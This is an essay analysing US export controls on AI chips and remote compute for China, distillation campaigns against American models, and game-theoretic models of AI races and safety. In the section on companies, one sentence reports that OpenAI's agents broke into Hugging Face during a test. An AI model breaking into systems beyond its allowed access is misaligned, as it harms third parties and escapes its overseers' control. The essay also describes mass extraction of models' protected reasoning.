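According to Chan, the main bottleneck is manufacturing. China can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuits. Chinese plants use an older generation of machines and print the same layer several times. Each extra pass adds cost and another chance of error, so fewer of the chips on each wafer work. The Chinese chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, together with a network of plants linked to Huawei, hope to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though Chan thinks commercial use is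 probably years away.

### Who needs a licence

An American server maker that wants to ship restricted chips to Shanghai must apply for an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The requirement still applies after the chips leave the country, so a distributor abroad who wants to send them on also needs permission. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims the same authority over many chips that foreign plants make with American technology, which allows BIS to restrict what TSMC ships from Taiwan.

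BIS announces in advance how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it will normally refuse, while under "case-by-case review" an applicant has a real chance of approval.

The October 2022 rules covered chipmaking as well as chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A ban on selling chips would achieve little if China could buy the machines to make its own.

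The first limits depended partly on how quickly a chip could exchange data with other chips, which matters when thousands of them train one model. Nvidia responded by making the H800, the chip DeepSeek used, with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced the data-speed test with one based on performance density, roughly the processing power in a given area of chip, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Slower connections therefore no longer kept a chip outside the limits. BIS also extended licensing to 43 countries to catch buyers who used intermediaries.

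A 2023 change also requires a company in an unrestricted country to get a licence if its ultimate parent is in China. Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS had to confirm in May 2026 that it was still enforcing this rule.

In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, to its export controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aims of the controls as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its chip industry. Chinese officials who regard the controls as an attack on their economy can cite the second aim as evidence.

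The Biden administration's last attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and limited how many some countries could receive. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), a company would also have needed a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. At the same time, BIS warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. So the administration was loosening the rules on where American chips could go while trying to discourage the use of Chinese ones.

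### Selling the H200

The US government changed its policy on chip sales to China more than once in 2025. It began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold there, which led Nvidia to take a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, according to Jin and colleagues. In July the government let the sales resume. In December Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, which is considerably more powerful.

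The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies because its TPP is about 16,000, roughly the same as the H100's, but Nvidia's newer chips, at around 36,000, do not.

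An exporter must also meet several conditions:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales mustn't delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter lists any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and a few other places.

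The cap on volume is looser than it may seem because it is a share of American sales, so a company can sell many units of a chip in China if the chip sells well in the United States. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no faster than the seller claims, but it can't determine how the buyer will use it, so BIS relies mostly on the buyer's own checks for that.

The rule treats the same company differently depending on where it puts its chips. If Alibaba wants H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou, BIS considers the application on its merits. If the data centre is in Malaysia, BIS still refuses by default. This may be because only direct shipments from the United States pass through the testing laboratory, but it seems strange to make it easier for Alibaba to put the chips in China than in Malaysia.

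### How chips and computing time escape

Some chips are smuggled into China despite the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, published in the summer of 2025, put the value of banned chips that had entered the country since April at $1 billion. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. Smuggling statistics are doubtful because they depend on what investigators find, but these sums are large enough to matter.

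Renting computing power was easier and mostly legal. BIS had told companies that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider wasn't sending the customer any hardware, software or technology. Business Standard's *Two more Chinese AI players prepare for IPOs* reported that Chinese firms rented from Microsoft and Amazon in South-East and West Asia. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and another start-up, MiniMax, together spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) over three years, nearly half of it on rented compute. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models in South-East Asia on chips they couldn't have imported.

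Mint describes another way around the controls. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, an American host such as Hugging Face can run the model on Nvidia chips for customers outside China. The developer gets users without needing the chips to serve them. The chips need no export licence because they never leave the host.

### The rule on rented chips

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Under its main test, a seller needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP.

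VOA puts the threshold at about 330 of Nvidia's newer, more advanced chips, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites about 750 H100s or H200s. Both are right, because the newer chips are more than twice as powerful.

The threshold of 12 million TPP allows only a small amount of compute for training. With 8-bit numbers, it equals 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model, would take about two years even if every chip worked at full speed, which never happens. American companies train on data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips. The threshold is enough to run a finished model for customers or adapt an existing one, but hardly enough to train a new frontier model.

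A separate rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The Commerce Department considers these five countries likely to let chips through to China. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they report each month, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement, with an exception for approved companies.

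Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy 5,000 of Nvidia's newest chips and rent 1,000 of them to Moonshot. The seller needs a licence both because the chips are going to Malaysia and because the 1,000 rented to Moonshot exceed the threshold. If the company built in Norway instead, only the second reason would apply. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe, where it may face the same limit.

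The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, its operator must get permission, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Under guidance BIS released on 1 December, some operators that already provide such services must have permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. BIS will decide each request on its merits, and nobody outside the government yet knows how many it will grant, so the rule could amount to nearly a ban or only a form of supervision.

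A Chinese developer could try to get around the limit by setting up a company elsewhere to rent the chips, or by paying a foreign company to train a model on its behalf. BIS's rules cover both, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The limit applies to a customer who trains models for a Chinese company or supplies them to one, and sellers must ask data centres who owns or controls their customers. If a data centre won't answer, the seller is liable, because BIS will presume that the seller knew. Sites that operate as a single pool also count together towards the limit. A developer might still rent a little under the limit from several unconnected data centres, but training one large model across them would be difficult.

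The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products and videos people see online, may be harder to police. Data centres can still provide compute for these systems as long as the data centres report it. Chinese internet companies rely on such systems for much of their ordinary business. But the same chips can train a language model, and a monitor would need to see what is running on them to tell the difference.

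BIS also acted to stop Chinese companies from having someone else order chips from factories on their behalf. A foreign chip factory now needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the company that designed them or the designer meets BIS's criteria.

The legal basis for restricting remote access to chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it was still pending in the Senate in May. BIS now maintains that one of its older rules already covered some remote-access arrangements, including those in which a Chinese company used most of a data centre's capacity. It has invited companies that read the rule differently to report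 themselves. A data centre operator who challenged BIS in court could cite the bureau's earlier advice.

The administration is also divided. BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that his department and several others had wanted for months to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, but that the Commerce Department controlled the decision. Trump said there were "two different views" and that he found both acceptable. Rush Doshi, a former Biden official, attributed the rule to a controversy over alleged Chinese espionage that led Jensen Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive a week earlier. If Doshi is right, the policy depends heavily on events and could change again.

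Beijing accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to respond. It has export controls of its own to use.

### Distillation and access to American models

Distillation gives a company that can't get enough chips another way to keep up. Anthropic says that some campaigns to collect American models' answers use thousands of fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 it reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its Claude models and attributed them to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers. VOA reports that OpenAI disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

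Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits a new architecture. A company could distil and also make real improvements, and Chan thinks Chinese laboratories in general do both. The count of exchanges comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. It measures attempts, not how much any Chinese model gained from them.

American companies provide most of the defences. They look for patterns of use that no ordinary customer would produce, block the accounts, and share information about them with each other. The White House has issued a memo on the problem, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that these campaigns are illegal, which suggests that the law is currently unclear.

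No export rule serves the same purpose. The control on model weights was dropped along with the Diffusion Rule, and it would have done little against distillation anyway, because the copier doesn't need the weights. The rule on rented chips has some indirect effect, since it can apply to a foreign data centre used to supply models to a Chinese company. Otherwise, the providers mostly decide who can use American models.

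How much a restriction on access achieves depends on what else the rival can do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes this for a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. A well-equipped adversary denied the model could build something comparable, steal it, distill it, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a competitor to release one. The paper treats each route as succeeding at random at some yearly rate, and the expected wait is one divided by the sum of those rates.

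In Commey's baseline the adversary's total rate is 0.95, so the wait is about 1.05 years. If distillation supplies 0.30 of that rate, blocking it leaves 0.65 and lengthens the wait to about a year and a half. If it supplies only 0.05, blocking it adds about three weeks. These rates are illustrative, but they show why people who disagree about how much China depends on distillation also disagree about whether stopping it is worth the effort.

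In Commey's model, ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, also have a rate, 0.70, so they wait about 1.43 years. They have fewer ways around a restriction than a foreign government does, so a broad limit on foreign access to American models could delay a hospital in Brazil more than it delays the PLA.

The assumption that the routes are independent doesn't fit China very well. Anthropic points out that a laboratory needs compute to make use of the answers it collects. Chip controls therefore weaken distillation too, and the two policies may achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects suggests.

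### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

The best recent evidence that the restrictions work is a Reuters report of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One source blamed the delay partly on better American defences against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects the interval to reach a year or more if it loses all access to compute abroad. A source thought its Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027.

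The sources are anonymous, and AI companies often miss release dates for internal reasons. The rule was only a week old, so it can't have caused Zhipu's earlier delay. The sources were forecasting the rule's effects, and the Moonshot forecast was for the worst case.

If the forecast is right, the American lead would grow by less than six months on average. Suppose that on the day Moonshot releases a model, it matches where American companies were five months earlier. It then falls further behind each day until its next release. With releases every six months, its lag grows from five months to eleven and averages eight. With releases once a year, the lag grows from five months to seventeen and averages eleven, so the average is three months longer and the maximum six months longer. A slower laboratory might also be further behind on release day, which would make both increases larger.

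The rule appears to be affecting business. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its partners to stop delivering servers to four South-East Asian countries. The site adds that Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

Some Chinese developers are less exposed. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on data centres abroad, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to adapt their systems to its processors. Chan told VOA that blocking distillation would affect intermediate releases first, because developers use other models' answers mainly to refine a model they have already trained. Losing rented compute would hurt the large initial training runs that flagship models require.

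The shortage of chips has also led Chinese engineers to build models that need less computing power and memory. These models commonly use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. DeepSeek found a way for a model to look back over a long document with less computation, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot and Alibaba store each of a model's numbers in as few as four bits, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. Ahead of GLM-5.5, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, by the company's own account, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

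Jin and colleagues looked for this response in public data. Around major American policy events, the rate at which Chinese developers copied language-model projects to work on them rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 among American developers. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute. This is only an association, and Chinese developers had other reasons to take up open models in those years, including the quality of the models. But the timing supports the idea that controls encourage developers to use less compute.

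Efficiency doesn't eliminate the disadvantage of having fewer chips, though, because an American laboratory can adopt a published Chinese method and apply it to far more chips. Running models also takes compute, so a country can have a model near the frontier and still be unable to offer it to everyone who wants it. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, users complained that it was painfully slow, and the company publicly acknowledged the problem.

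### Sell the chips or keep them?

One argument for selling American chips to China is that Chinese companies that can't buy them work with Huawei and Cambricon instead, fixing the software and reporting faults. Chan says the controls pushed these companies towards a closed system that excludes American technology. Developers who can buy Nvidia chips have much less reason to work with Chinese chipmakers, and the money they spend on Nvidia doesn't fund Huawei's next design.

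*China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, warned that Chinese chipmakers would fill the gap that US chip controls left in China, then supply poorer countries without requiring a licence. On this view, the United States is giving up a market it dominated, and the influence that comes with it, to delay China by a few months.

Supporters of sales can also argue that licensed chips are easier to track than smuggled ones. The January rule requires the seller to name remote users and a laboratory to check the chips, and smuggled chips avoid both requirements. The H200 is no longer Nvidia's best product, so American companies would still have better chips than their Chinese rivals. And four years of controls have not stopped Chinese laboratories from following closely behind American ones.

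Some of the evidence for this case is weak. The opinion piece emphasized that Z.ai's GLM-4.5 ran on eight H20 chips, but running a finished model takes far less compute than training one, and the H20 is an American chip. The writer also thought that Huawei was quickly filling the gap, which is hard to reconcile with a projected output of 4% of Nvidia's a year later.

Opponents of sales argue that imported H200s would add to China's total compute rather than replace Chinese chips. Chinese plants can't yet make enough advanced chips to meet demand, so Huawei can probably sell whatever it produces. The extra compute would go into models that compete with American ones or that the PLA might use. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's efforts to make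 its own.

Beijing also has strong reason to continue those efforts whatever Washington sells. China set out its ambitions for the industry in 2014, long before the controls on AI chips, although Chan thinks that American restrictions greatly accelerated the work. Washington restricted the H20 and then allowed it again within a few months, so Chinese planners would be reckless to rely on American supply. Anthropic adds that sales might even help Huawei abroad, because if Chinese customers can buy Nvidia chips, Huawei has more of its own left to export.

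The case against selling chips to China looks stronger than the case for it over the next year or two. Chinese companies say that a lack of compute holds them back, and both sides of the debate expect more chips to help them. The balance over ten years is much less clear. Chan concludes that the controls slow China's AI now but may speed up its chip industry later. He would keep them while putting most of the effort into AI at home.

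Whether chip controls are worthwhile depends partly on when AI will matter most. Anthropic expects systems of enormous importance by 2028, and if it is right, delaying China now is worth facing a stronger Huawei in 2032. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, would worry more about the chip industry China will have built by the time AI is widely used.

Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Chan will be watching for models trained entirely on Chinese chips. If one comes within a few months of the best American models, Washington will have lost much of its leverage, whether or not it keeps selling chips to China. If no such model appears, the controls will have more time to work than their critics expect.

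## When a lead makes developers more careful

Chip controls may lengthen the American lead, but a longer lead makes AI safer only if developers use the extra time for precautions. Amodei and Anthropic expect they would. This expectation holds in some mathematical models of races between teams or states, but under conditions that American companies don't clearly meet.

### Why a leader can afford precautions

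*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. The losers' precautions don't affect these probabilities, because the losers never finish their AIs.

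A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much it minds the other team winning. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one is ahead by d, a gap in capability measured on the same scale as safety rather than in months. If d is 0.2, the follower has to take 0.2 less precaution than the leader just to draw level.

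If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability just under s − d, so that is what winning is worth to it. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

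The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = d/e, or complete safety if d/e is 1 or more.

With a lead of d = 0.2 and enmity of e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2, but it gets (1 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.2 by letting the leader win, so it gains nothing from the cut. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and reduces the chance of disaster to 20%. Halving the enmity to 0.25 has the same effect. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the lead or the enmity between the United States and China.

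Anthropic's premise that a bigger lead makes the leader more careful therefore holds in this model. But reducing enmity works just as well, and a policy that lengthens the lead may also increase enmity. If chip controls doubled both the lead and the enmity in the example, the leader's safety would still be 0.4. Given Beijing's reaction to the controls so far, this could easily happen.

### What the teams know about each other

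Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table applies their formulas to teams with maximum enmity (e = 1) and capabilities between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
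| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams also know each other's capabilities, two strong teams may discover that they are close and both cut corners. Even so, sharing this knowledge can be safer than keeping it private if enmity between teams is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking.

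Adding teams usually raises the risk, except in a race where teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case, more teams make a weak winner less likely.

In the model, the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a quantity called decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 1, a score 0.2 higher than the rival's gives a 55% chance of winning, and at 20 it gives 98%. As decisiveness increases without limit, the leader's safety approaches d/e, as in the older model.

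More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of victory by more. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In other races, public knowledge mostly reduces the danger, because a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to take risks.

Washington and Beijing know a good deal about each other's published models but much less about the ones companies keep private. Whether knowing more would make them safer depends on how decisive the race is. Anthropic argues that small leads grow. If so, a slight edge could decide the race, and the two sides would be most reckless when they could see they were nearly level. But if Dan Wang is right that the first superintelligence would bring no decisive advantage, neither side has much to gain from cutting corners.

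### When the follower gambles

In the d/e model, the follower never causes a disaster because the leader limits its precautions just enough to stay ahead. A real follower might still deploy a dangerous system. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) allow for this in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where states can use a technology before they have learned how to make it safe.

They find that a lead lowers the shared risk if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the follower isn't very capable. The follower then leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. But if the rivals are very hostile and the follower is fairly close behind, it cuts corners in the hope of winning. In that situation the lead adds to the shared risk, which falls when the follower catches up.

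This is awkward for American policy because China, which is several months behind, capable, and increasingly hostile to the controls, looks more like the dangerous case than the safe one. A two-year lead might put Chinese laboratories so far behind that taking risks to catch up would be pointless, but a ten-month lead might only make them more desperate. Half-successful controls could therefore be worse for safety than either very successful ones or none.

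There is little evidence yet that Chinese developers are gambling in this way. American testers found weak safeguards in a DeepSeek model, but these could be due to inexperience or indifference as well as to such a gamble. The follower also has to be racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China isn't obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, but that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

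They recommend that countries share what they learn about making AI do what its developers intend, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns that making a dangerous technology somewhat safer may persuade states that were holding back to use it, which can raise the total risk. That seems a reason for care in sharing safety methods for weapons that the American and Chinese armies have so far declined to field. It is a weaker objection to sharing them for chatbots and coding agents, which companies in both countries already sell.

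A leader could also trade away some of its advantage. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because both sides do better by keeping it. But when being first is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the two sides falls within a certain range. Washington currently restricts both chips and access to models, which leaves it little to offer in such a trade.

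### Sabotage

A follower can also try to slow the leader down. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival achieve lasting dominance. The state might begin with cyberattacks and, if they failed, bomb data centres. The three expected this threat to deter any country from bidding for dominance, much as the threat of retaliation deters a nuclear attack.

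If they are right, a long lead may not give the leader much quiet time for safety work, because its rivals have more reason to attack as it gets closer to superintelligence. The leader might respond by slowing down and showing rivals what it is doing. Or it might hide the project and hurry to finish, which would leave less time for testing and fewer outsiders able to spot mistakes.

In the d/e model, a follower has some reason not to sabotage the leader. In the example with d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, letting the leader win is worth 0.2 to the follower. If sabotage halves the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety drops from 0.4 to 0.2, and the follower's payoff drops to 0.1. Minor sabotage therefore hurts the country that carries it out. To benefit, the follower would have to turn its deficit into a lead of more than 0.1, or stop the leader's project completely, an outcome the model doesn't include.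 Either would take a large attack, the kind most likely to start a war.

Rendall and colleagues give practical reasons to doubt that states would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a programme. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely to risk a nuclear war over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked one in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

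The point about science fiction is already becoming less convincing. A Chinese official who believed what Trump and Bessent say about winning in AI would have a reason to consider sabotage. The danger of war is still a strong deterrent to bombing data centres, but a much weaker one to a cyberattack that the victim might mistake for an accident.

### Racing and deregulation

Governments also choose how careful to be through the rules they set for companies. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to stay ahead in the race. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and warned in the same speech about authoritarian regimes' use of AI. A month later, OpenAI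 described a CCP "determined to overtake us by 2030" in its advice on the White House's AI plan.

If the United States and China each loosen their AI rules for fear of the other, both accept more danger and neither gains an advantage. This is the race in Armstrong's model, with governments as the teams. A government can stop its own companies from undercutting each other on safety, but nobody can impose rules on both countries.

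Abiri tests the Regulation Sacrifice by its own standard, national security, and argues that three assumptions behind it are false:

- Deregulation produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- Rules slow innovation down. According to Abiri, companies report that well-designed rules make development smoother, and environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD".
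- Greater speed makes a country more secure. Abiri expects deregulation to leave it more exposed to disinformation and cyberattacks at first, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

The shrinking gap is a good reason not to give up permanent protections for a temporary advantage. But it also counts against Anthropic, because a lead that disappears within months doesn't leave years for safety work. The percentages compare test scores, so they don't show how long China takes to catch up.

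The car example is less convincing, since electric carmakers also benefited from subsidies and falling battery prices. Some safety rules, such as mandatory testing before release, do take time. But if Astral Codex Ten is right that the rules under discussion would cost very little, abolishing them would gain America almost nothing.

Abiri is most persuasive about dangers at home. If an American model helps someone in Ohio grow a pathogen, a six-month lead over the best Chinese model does not protect the victims. A lead protects Americans from what China might do, which is only part of the risk from AI.

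### How well the models fit states and companies

The d/e rule depends on the gap between the top two teams, whatever country they are in. Suppose one American company is 0.2 ahead of the best Chinese laboratory but only 0.02 ahead of another American company. With e = 0.5, its safety level is 0.04, not the 0.4 it would be if the Chinese laboratory were its closest competitor, so its lead over China does not make it more careful.

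Common rules would make the American companies behave more like a single team, and the gap to China would then start to count.

Companies in democratic countries could use a national lead for safety if they made the agreement Amodei proposes, or if a law bound them all equally. Without either, the lead gives each company very little room to be more careful. Politicians who cite the race with China as a reason to reject common rules are therefore rejecting what would give American companies that room.

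Enmity between companies may also be high. A company that loses the market might go bankrupt, and its shareholders would then lose their whole investment, which is the most they could lose in a disaster. In purely financial terms, e is then close to 1. The people who run the company presumably care about more than its share price, but investors and competitors still put pressure on them.

For states, enmity (e) may even exceed 1, the highest value Armstrong and colleagues consider. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which amounts to an e above 1.

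States and companies can cause a disaster without winning the race, contrary to the assumption that only the winner can. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no company had won. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster. When enmity is high, this makes each state take less care, because some of the benefit of its precautions goes to its rival.

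They also consider differences between political systems. If democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. They expect democracies to mind disasters more because democracies tend to try harder to avoid casualties in war. That may not carry over to AI, where a disaster could threaten the CCP's hold on power as well as Chinese lives.

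### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

In Armstrong's model, the leader can use its lead only for safety. A real company could use it to launch more products or get further ahead, and a real government could use it to seek military dominance. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the lead for safety assumes the government wants to do this, whereas the Trump administration has pursued dominance and shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intended.

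The history of nuclear weapons gives little reason to expect that a lead will make developers more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the Manhattan Project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, but it still expanded its force to more than 1,000 by 1965.

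Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race to show how the fear of being behind leads to risk-taking, and the years before 1961 fit that well. The years afterwards don't fit the idea that a leader relaxes, because the Americans didn't slow down even with a ten-to-one lead. However, they may have expected the Soviet Union to catch up, and a count of missiles doesn't measure precautions.

Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview only to selected partners is a better example of a leader using its position for safety. For such a head start to succeed, Commey says, the chosen defenders must put their protections in place before adversaries obtain a similar model and before the public release. Commey's baseline assumes that adversaries take about a year on average to obtain one. If defenders take six months on average, and both times vary at random as Commey assumes, a six-month head start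 succeeds about 52% of the time and a one-year head start 64%. Keeping the head start at six months but halving the defenders' average time to three months raises the success rate to 74%. On these assumptions, helping defenders repair their software twice as fast improves the odds more than doubling the head start.

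## How Washington sets safety rules against the race with China

Common rules would let American companies use part of the country's lead over China to work on safety, but Washington has to write them. Joe Biden and Donald Trump have both tried since 2023, with China in mind. Biden treated safety testing as part of staying ahead. Trump has usually treated binding rules as a threat to the lead, although the documents he has signed contain more safety work than his speeches suggest.

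### Testing and adoption under Biden

In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law giving presidents some power over private industry. The order required companies to share their safety test results with the government before releasing a sufficiently capable model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). The threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute, more than any developer was known to have used at the time. The order did not let the government stop a release.

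In October 2024, a national security memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the main office for voluntary testing of companies' models before release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The memorandum also pressed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, warned that America could squander its lead by putting AI to use too slowly. In this plan, testing helps agencies adopt AI faster, because they can rely on a model sooner if they know how it fails.

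Biden's record is a poor guide to what strict rules would cost, since he asked companies for little more than information.

### Dominance as policy

Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed his own, which made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write a plan. The new order placed no requirements on AI companies and did not mention any rival country.

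*Winning the Race*, the White House's AI plan, came out in July 2025. In the foreword, Trump wrote that global competitors were racing to exploit AI, and that America needed "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan directed agencies to remove rules that hindered AI, and to consider how strictly a state regulates AI before giving that state AI-related funding. But it also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models for national security risks, and called for research into how models work and how to control them. Rivalry with China therefore justified some safety work as well as deregulation, as long as the safety work was voluntary for companies.

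### The fight over state laws

Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so several states wrote their own. California's law of September 2025 requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects employee whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois requires safety audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and California has since created a process for validating the auditors. The California and New York laws don't require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model.

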